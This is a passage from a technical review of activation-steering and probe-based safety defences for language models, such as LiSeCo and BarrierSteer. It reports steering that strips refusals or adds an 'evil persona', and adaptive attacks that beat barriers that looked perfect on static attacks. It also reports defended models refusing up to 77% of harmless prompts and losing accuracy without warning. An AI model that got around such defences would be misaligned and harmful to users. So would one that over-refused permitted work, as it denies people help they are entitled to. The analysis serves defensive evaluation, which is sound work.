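A probe learns from hidden states that the model computed from real text, but a correction creates hidden states of a different kind. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that adding a steering vector almost always puts the model into a state that no prompt could have produced.

The proof uses the fact that there are far fewer prompts than hidden states. A prompt is a sequence of tokens, so one could in principle list all prompts. At a given layer, each token position in each prompt yields one point in the space of hidden states. A list of points takes up no volume in a continuous space, just as the whole numbers take up no length on a line. So a push that starts at one of these points will almost certainly miss all the others.

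Mishra and colleagues consider the squared distance between the steered state for one prompt and the ordinary state for another, as a function of the model's parameters and the steering vector. For common transformer designs this function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Silvestre and colleagues used the same fact about their determinant. An earlier result shows that two different prompts almost never produce the same hidden state, so the distance is almost always positive when the steering vector is zero. The function is therefore not zero everywhere, and for a randomly drawn model and steering vector the two states coincide with probability zero.

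In practice, people choose steering vectors rather than drawing them at random, so two further theorems deal with chosen vectors. One covers the difference between the average hidden states of two sets of prompts. The other covers a vector designed to make the steered state match a particular prompt's state at one position. Such a vector exists, but the two states almost surely differ again at the next position.

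The theorems apply to a fixed vector added at every position, not to corrections that depend on the hidden state. For LiSeCo, a simpler argument leads to the same conclusion. LiSeCo places every state it corrects exactly on the plane w·h = k. Ordinary hidden states come from countably many prompts and positions, so their values of w·h are also countable, whereas k can be any real number. Unless k happens to equal one of those values, the plane contains no ordinary hidden state.

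Both arguments assume exact arithmetic, while real models round their numbers. Mishra and colleagues still found no collisions, even in a model with heavily rounded weights, but they leave open how close steered states are to ordinary ones. Neither argument settles this, since a push of one billionth would also make a state unreachable while barely affecting the later layers.

Experiments by Mishra and colleagues give some idea of where the steered states lie. They used three models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and two kinds of steering, one that removes refusals and one that gives the model an evil persona, with ten prompts for each. A search algorithm that recovers a prompt from its hidden states, one token at a time, worked on the ordinary states but failed at the first token for every prompt on the steered states. When they made it accept the nearest token anyway, it usually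 reconstructed the original prompt, which the model then answered as it does without steering.

This is a problem for a probe trained on ordinary states. If corrections behave in the same way, the ordinary state closest to a corrected state is the harmful one it came from. In the first example above, the corrected state (2, 0) is 2 units from the harmful examples and about 4.5 units from the harmless ones. The probe classifies it as safe because it lies on the safe side of a plane, although no safe training example is near it. The probe's accuracy on ordinary text doesn't show whether it classifies such states correctly, because its classification of all of them could change without affecting that accuracy.

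The later layers may also behave unexpectedly when they receive such a state. Mishra and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3-8B that its developers had trained to withstand disturbances to its hidden states. The model gave no harmful answers under a simple prompt attack, but 91% of its answers were harmful when steering removed its refusals. A safety correction pushes in the opposite direction, so this figure does not measure the risk of such a correction. But the result shows that a model's behaviour on ordinary states can be a poor guide to its behaviour on steered ones.

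As with value functions, the obvious remedy is to collect new training data from the corrected model. The published training procedures for LiSeCo and BarrierSteer use only states from uncorrected runs.

### Random draws and text already written

Even if the later layers respond as intended, a hidden state determines only the probabilities of the next token. Suppose a correction lowers the probability that an answer begins with "Sure" from 70% to 10% and raises that of "Sorry" from 30% to 90%. The model then always refuses under greedy search, but it still complies one time in ten when tokens are drawn at random. A user who asks 20 times then has an 88% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

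The LiSeCo experiments hardly test this. Cheng and Amo Alonso let the model draw only from the most probable tokens that together make up 30% of the probability. Whenever the most probable token had a probability of 30% or more, the model was therefore certain to choose it. In the example, the model would never have written "Sure" after the correction. Many applications draw from a much wider range of tokens, so an unlikely harmful word has a real chance of appearing.

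A small risk per token also adds up over a long answer. If each token has a 0.1% chance of turning the text harmful despite the correction, and these chances are independent, a 500-token answer has a 39% chance of turning harmful. In practice, failures probably cluster in a few answers, which would lower the 39% figure.

Another problem is that a correction can return the hidden state to the learned safe set after the model has already written harmful text. The hidden state at the end of an answer reflects the whole text, so an accurate probe would detect the harm before the correction. But the correction changes only the hidden state and leaves the dangerous instructions on the user's screen. This can't happen in CBF-LLM, because it scores the text itself and its filter can raise the score only by changing what is written. To prevent the problem with hidden states, a system would have to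 check the barrier's value before each correction and delete text when the value is too low.

### Static and adaptive attacks on BarrierSteer

BarrierSteer provides the clearest evidence of how much hidden states and text can differ in safety under attack. The revised paper by Tran and colleagues adds an adaptive attack, optimised against the defended model, to the nine static ones. The table gives attack success rates for two of the four models.

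| Model | Static attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 53% ± 23 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.28% | 1.6% |

Gemma looked like the safer of the two on the static attacks, none of which succeeded against it, but more than half of the attempts succeeded under the adaptive attack. The large spread means some of the trained barriers held up much better than others. A perfect score on fixed prompts is evidently a poor guide to what an attacker can achieve.

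Llama's low rate under both kinds of attack is encouraging, but the barrier may be only partly responsible, because Llama was harder to attack than Gemma even without a defence.

These rates do not show which claim fails on Gemma. The attack may have found hidden states that satisfy the barriers but still lead to harmful text, or states that BarrierSteer's single step fails to bring into the learned safe set, which is likely with a small α. Recording the barrier values after each correction in the successful attacks would distinguish the two cases. If the values are all zero or positive, the learned safe set is wrong, and a stronger correction will not help. If many are negative, a larger α might help.

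### From provable safety to a conditional guarantee

The wording of BarrierSteer's claims has changed along with the evidence. In the February 2026 version, the main theorem states that the hidden state stays in the safe set, and adds in parentheses "i.e., safety guarantees for LLM". The conclusion describes barrier functions as a way to build language models with "provable safety guarantees". These claims contradict the limitations section of the same version, which states that the guarantees apply to hidden representations and that a state the method classifies as safe can still produce unsafe output.

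The revised abstract now makes this concession, accurately describing the guarantees as "conditional on the learned barriers capturing the intended safety property". LiSeCo's inventors also narrowed their claim from the output to the hidden states.

However, the conclusion that the text is safe depends almost entirely on the condition that the barriers capture the safety property. That property concerns the text, so the barriers would have to account correctly for the later layers, the random draws and the rest of the answer. If they do, the theorem adds only that the controller can keep a vector in a given region. The revised paper offers tests as evidence that the condition is approximately true, but the adaptive attack suggests that it often isn't true for Gemma.

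### Statistical guarantees

Another approach is to give up certainty and prove a limit on how often a system fails. This requires a sample of cases that represents future ones, but no model of how hidden states change.

Conformal prediction can limit how often a probe rules out the correct label. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) trains probes on the hidden states of the prompt to predict properties of the answer before the model writes it. A score measures how badly each possible label fits, and a validation set shows how large this score usually is for the correct label. Suppose there are 99 validation prompts and the user accepts a 10% error rate. The threshold is then the 90th smallest of the correct labels' 99 scores. For a new prompt from the same source, the correct label's score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores, so it exceeds the threshold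 at most 10% of the time. The system keeps every label whose score is at or below the threshold, and acts only if a single label remains.

Since the labels describe the text the model wrote, this guarantee also covers the later layers and the choice of tokens. To keep the guarantee, the probe often has to abstain. When predicting the answer the model would reach after reasoning step by step, the probes gave confident predictions for an average of 37% of the test data.

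An average error rate can also be misleading for safety. If 5% of prompts lead to harmful answers, a probe that calls everything harmless is wrong only 5% of the time and meets a 10% limit. Calibrating on harmful cases alone would avoid this. The guarantee also requires the validation and test data to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A correction breaks this requirement because the corrected model's answers no longer come from the same source as the validation answers. One would then have to recalibrate on answers from the corrected model.

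A more direct method ignores the hidden states and counts harmful answers. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard tool for estimating a proportion, to the answers a model gives to one prompt. If none of n independent answers is harmful, the probability of harm is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

with 95% confidence. For 300 answers this is about 1%, and for 3,000 it is about 0.1%. To show that the probability is below one in a million, one would need about three million harmless answers.

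Nazeri and colleagues mainly contribute a lower bound on the probability that a model produces a harmful answer. Their algorithm uses features of the hidden states to decide which branches of the tree of possible answers to explore first, so that it can find harmful answers too rare for ordinary sampling to find. Because the hidden states only guide the search, an error in reading them makes the bound less useful but not false. Using a probe this way is safer than relying on its classification. However, a lower bound can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe.

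*C-SafeGen* (2026) gives an upper bound on the risk of a generation configuration and identifies a set of configurations whose risk stays below a chosen level. The configuration could include LiSeCo's limit or BarrierSteer's α, so an operator could choose the correction strength based on its certified effect on the text. C-SafeGen uses a fixed guardrail model to classify text as harmful, so that model's mistakes affect the bound.

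*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) addresses those mistakes by bounding a judge's error rate on text from one generator, using a sample of independent prompts and answers. In principle one could combine the two kinds of bound. If the guardrail flags at most 1% of answers, and at most 2% are harmful but unflagged, then at most 3% are harmful. If each bound holds with 95% confidence, both hold with at least 90% confidence. The bound on the judge's errors applies only to the generator that produced the sample, so adding a correction or changing its strength would require a new bound.

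Together, these methods can estimate how often prompts lead to harmful text, which no theorem about hidden states does. But they assume that future prompts resemble the sample, and attackers deliberately choose prompts that don't. In BarrierSteer's tests on Gemma, the nine static attacks produced no harmful answers. If each attack supplied one prompt for each of the 80 test requests, there were 720 prompts, and treating them as independent gives an upper bound of about 0.4% on the attack success rate, with 95% confidence. That bound may well be correct for prompts from the same nine attacks, but the adaptive attack succeeded 53% of the time.

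## What the corrections cost in fluency, ability and refusals

Attack success rates measure how corrections affect responses to harmful requests. A deployed system also checks harmless requests, and wrongly moving a hidden state may make the answer less fluent or less accurate, or turn it into a refusal. LiSeCo, SaP and BarrierSteer try to limit this damage by keeping the change to the hidden state small. The length of that change is easy to compute but poorly predicts how much the text will change.

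### The shortest correction may not be the mildest

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, write the model's last step as

P = softmax(U h)

where h is the last layer's hidden state and the matrix U turns it into one score per token. Suppose h has two entries, x and y, and the model has three tokens to choose from to complete "The capital of France is". The scores are 2x for "Paris", 0.2y for "Lyon" and −2x for "Rome", so x affects the output much more than y.

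The hidden state is (1, 0), which gives "Paris" a probability of 87%. A badly trained barrier, b = y − x, equals −1 here and classifies this harmless state as unsafe. Each correction in the table raises the barrier to exactly zero. The last column shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original probabilities, which CBF-LLM minimises.

| Correction | Length | Paris | Lyon | Rome | Divergence |
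|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0 |
| (−0.5, 0.5), the shortest | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.175 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.04 |

Raising y by 1 hardly affects the answer, but lowering x by the same amount makes the answer no better than a guess. The shortest correction partly raises y and partly lowers x, and it changes the probabilities more than 70 times as much as raising y alone.

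For a small correction, the divergence is about half the variance of the changes in the tokens' scores, weighted by the original probabilities. A controller could minimise this quantity instead of the correction's length. At the last layer the task would still be a quadratic program, but a correction at layer 20 passes through the remaining layers first, so calculating its effect on the scores takes more computation. A small effect on the output is desirable only when the request is harmless, because a correction is supposed to change the response to a harmful request.

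### Linear gains and quadratic losses

Doubling a small correction doubles the changes in the scores and therefore quadruples the divergence. Wolf and colleagues derive a similar pattern for a fixed steering vector of strength r. They define alignment as the probability of an acceptable answer minus the probability of an unacceptable one. If the vector shifts the final hidden state in a direction that separates the two kinds of answer, alignment is at least

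tanh(m r + arctanh(A₀))

where A₀ is the alignment without steering and m depends on how well the direction separates the answers. To measure helpfulness, they use the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question. They assume that the vector acts like random noise on the scores of the most probable tokens there. In the tightest form of their bound, a probability that starts at P₀ is then at most

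P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 + c²r²/2))

where c measures the strength of the noise. The table uses A₀ = −0.5, P₀ = 0.8 and m = c = 0.5.

| Strength r | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, at least | −0.50 | −0.05 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Helpfulness, at most | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

Increasing the strength of the push from 0 to 1 raises the alignment bound by 0.45 and lowers the helpfulness bound by 0.02. Increasing it from 2 to 4 raises the alignment bound by a similar amount but lowers the helpfulness bound by 0.16, so a moderate push gives the best trade-off.

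In tests on Llama 2 13B, alignment followed the predicted curve, and scores on MMLU and a coding test peaked near zero strength. A strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse the model's behaviour and reduced helpfulness only modestly. These results are better evidence for the general shape than for the quadratic law, because any smooth curve with a peak at zero looks like a parabola near the peak, and Wolf and colleagues fitted the curvature to the data. The helpfulness bound also holds only with probability 1 − 2/T, where T is the number of tokens that share most of the probability, which gives 80% for ten tokens.

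Later studies found similar patterns without testing the formula. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), as steering towards a chosen type of question grew stronger, fluency stayed high at first for most types, then fell. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that stronger uniform steering made a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, less coherent. *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* (2024) reports that the best strength also depends on the goal, so its method adjusts the strength at every generation step.

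Wolf and colleagues assume that the vector acts in every context. A safety filter does not reduce quality on requests where its barrier never fires, so the average loss of quality depends on how often the barrier fires when it shouldn't and how much damage each correction does.

### BarrierSteer at seven strengths

BarrierSteer's α controls the size of the corrections, but not which hidden states the barriers classify as unsafe. Tran and colleagues varied α on Qwen2-1.5B, and the table shows the results as percentages.

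| α | Static attacks | Adaptive attack | XSTest refusals | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 23.9 | 62.0 | 27.6 | 55.7 | 24.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 56.8 | 28.0 | 55.7 | 13.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.7 | 24.8 | 29.4 | 55.7 | 13.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 12.7 | 60.1 | 50.2 | 12.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 66.5 | 45.9 | 11.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 69.7 | 43.6 | 10.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 74.1 | 40.5 | 9.3 |
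| 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 76.9 | 37.8 | 7.3 |

Static attacks almost never succeed even at the lowest strength, so only the adaptive attack gives a reason to use a higher one. Raising α from 0.001 to 0.01 cuts the adaptive attack's success rate by 32 points and raises the refusal rate on harmless prompts by only 1.4 points, or about four of the 250 prompts. Raising α to 0.1 cuts the success rate by another 12 points but adds 31 points to the refusal rate. At α = 1, the model refuses more than three quarters of the harmless prompts and loses more than half of its advantage over random guessing (25%) on MMLU.

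Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 27.6% to 76.9%. The model always chose the most probable token, so an answer could change only if a barrier flagged a hidden state. The barriers therefore wrongly flagged hidden states in at least 49% of these prompts, probably because they were trained only on answers to harmful requests.

No single correction strength α suits all four models. On Ministral-8B, α = 0.1 cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 74% to 20% with almost no increase in refusals, and GSM8K accuracy fell by less than two points. At α = 0.2, refusals rose to 68% and GSM8K accuracy fell from 63% to 10%. On Llama-2-7B, even α = 1 raised refusals only from 42% to 49%.

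On Gemma-2-9B, stronger corrections brought no clear benefit. The adaptive attack succeeded 70% of the time without a defence and 64% to 73% at six of the seven correction strengths (α). The 53% quoted earlier comes from the most favourable setting, α = 0.1. Raising α from 0.01 to 1 lowered the attack's success rate only from 73% to 67%, so the learned safe set is a likelier problem than weak corrections. The same increase lowered the GSM8K score from 73.8% to 67.2%.

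### The fall in GSM8K on the smallest model

Qwen scores about 13% on GSM8K even at α = 0.001, roughly half its score without a defence. Other methods show the same fall. All figures in this table are percentages.

| Method | Qwen GSM8K | Qwen MMLU | Qwen XSTest refusals | Gemma GSM8K | Gemma MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 24.94 | 55.69 | 27.60 | 74.22 | 71.86 |
| Self-Reminder | 31.01 | 54.96 | 36.40 | 72.78 | 71.72 |
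| Circuit Breaker | 26.71 | 55.64 | 26.53 | 73.44 | 70.94 |
| ReFT-r1 | 22.92 | 55.55 | 76.93 | 73.74 | 71.31 |
| ActAdd | 12.43 | 55.71 | 32.00 | 73.69 | 71.86 |
| Directional Ablation | 13.12 | 54.76 | 34.80 | 49.51 | 66.16 |
| SaP | 12.63 | 55.69 | 29.47 | 73.72 | 71.86 |
| BarrierSteer | 12.95 | 55.65 | 29.44 | 73.65 | 71.87 |

Tran and colleagues write that BarrierSteer maintains GSM8K performance, but this is not true for Qwen. They do not explain why in the main tables or the appendices.

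The corrections may have done real damage, since a solution takes many tokens and one wrong number can ruin it. As the one-dimensional example showed, BarrierSteer's corrections can be large even when α is small. But four such different methods are unlikely to have done equal damage.

A shared cause, such as the software that applies the corrections or the format of the prompts, would explain the similarity better. Intervening at layer 20 is not enough to cause the fall, since ReFT-r1 also intervenes there and loses only two points. Running the same software with every correction set to zero would be a simple test. If the score stayed near 13%, the corrections would not be the cause.

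On Gemma, only directional ablation does serious harm, and other tests show the same pattern. It lowered the model's score on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions, from 65.8% to 33.1%, and its rating on MT-Bench, the conversation test, from 7.19 to 4.96 out of 10. BarrierSteer left both almost unchanged, at 64.9% and 7.15. Tran and colleagues also tried applying directional ablation only where a barrier fired, but they reported attack success and not ability, so it is unclear whether this restriction would have prevented the damage.

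### What the usual tests miss

Multiple-choice tests can miss most of the damage. Directional ablation halved Gemma's IFEval score but lowered its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, by only half a point. With ReFT-r1, Qwen kept almost the same MMLU score but refused 77% of the harmless prompts. The Top-2 version of BarrierSteer had a similar effect at α = 1, with an MMLU score of 54% and a refusal rate of 74%.

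Perplexity, the main measure of text quality in the LiSeCo experiments, has a different weakness. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compared three steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning on four models of up to 14 billion parameters. The task was to make each model write about one of 60 concepts, such as carrots. When steering succeeded on the base models, the text became less fluent and followed the prompt less closely. A language model rated the fluency, and its ratings agreed reasonably well with human ratings.

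The rank correlation between perplexity and rated fluency was zero, which agrees with Cheng and colleagues' own ratings in 2024. Perplexity can be low for repetitive text such as "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" and high for original, fluent sentences. The type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency. It detects repetition well but may miss subtler faults, as Macocco and colleagues point out.

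These fluency results come from adding a topic, whereas a safety method is meant to remove harmful content. In a separate test, steering removed toxicity better than prompting or fine-tuning did. Steering towards a concept had little effect on the instruction-tuned versions of the models, which are closer to deployed chatbots, and they stayed fluent. A steering method may therefore have different side effects on a chatbot than on a base model.

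Text can also be fluent without making sense as a whole. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that declines in knowledge or fluency did not predict the loss of coherence under steering. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, while relevance to the topic was 44.0 and about 80, respectively.

GSM8K tests whether a model can still reason through several steps when many of its tokens are corrected, but school arithmetic rarely sounds dangerous, so the test can miss false alarms on sensitive subjects. XSTest covers some of those subjects but counts refusals, so a wrong or incoherent answer can pass. Neither perplexity nor the type-token ratio would reveal over-refusal, because a polite refusal is fluent.

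A fair comparison of defences would hold quality fixed. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) does this on two of its benchmarks, counting a steering effect only at strengths where fluency and adherence to the prompt both score above 85 out of 100. A similar rule for Qwen might allow a refusal rate of at most 30% on XSTest. That rule would exclude ReFT-r1. BarrierSteer at α = 0.01 would qualify, with an adaptive attack success rate of 25%, compared with 49% for Circuit Breaker and 63% for SaP.

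### Correcting the answer or stopping it

A system can also use a probe to decide whether to answer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that informed the probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini. The paper's probes use the hidden states of the user's prompt to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. If the score is above a threshold, the system can respond with a safety measure instead of answering as usual.

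False alarms are a particular problem in this field because harmful requests resemble the everyday work of security staff and, to some extent, ordinary programming. Kramár and colleagues therefore gave false alarms on ordinary harmless requests the most weight when they chose the threshold. They also tested a version with two thresholds, in which requests with low scores pass, those with high scores count as attacks, and a language model classifies the rest. This version missed fewer attacks than the language model alone and used that model less than 10% of the time. But their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Cunningham and colleagues, whose probes check the answer as it is generated, also built two-stage classifiers.

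If the probe raises no alarm, a harmless request gets the model's normal answer, whether the system is designed to stop flagged answers or correct them. After a false alarm, a system that stops may refuse or cut the answer short, while one that corrects still gives an answer. Tran and colleagues see this as the advantage of steering, since a detector can block a response but can't guide the model to a safe alternative.

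Their Qwen results partly support them. The first alarm in an answer comes before any correction, so it does not depend on α. If the barriers were the same at every strength, a system that stopped at the first alarm would have cut off its answers to at least 49% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Correction at α = 0.01 raised refusals by only about two points. An inaccurate barrier can therefore be tolerable when the correction is weak, but stopping answers requires an accurate one. An operator who wanted to stop answers could, however, set the threshold above zero so that only larger violations count, average the scores over several tokens as Cunningham and colleagues do in training, or use a second model as a check.

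Stopping has the advantage that the user notices the refusal and can rephrase the question or look elsewhere. A user who gets a corrected answer has no sign that the system interfered. If the fall in Qwen's GSM8K score is real, the model now gives wrong answers, without warning, to about half the problems it would otherwise have solved.
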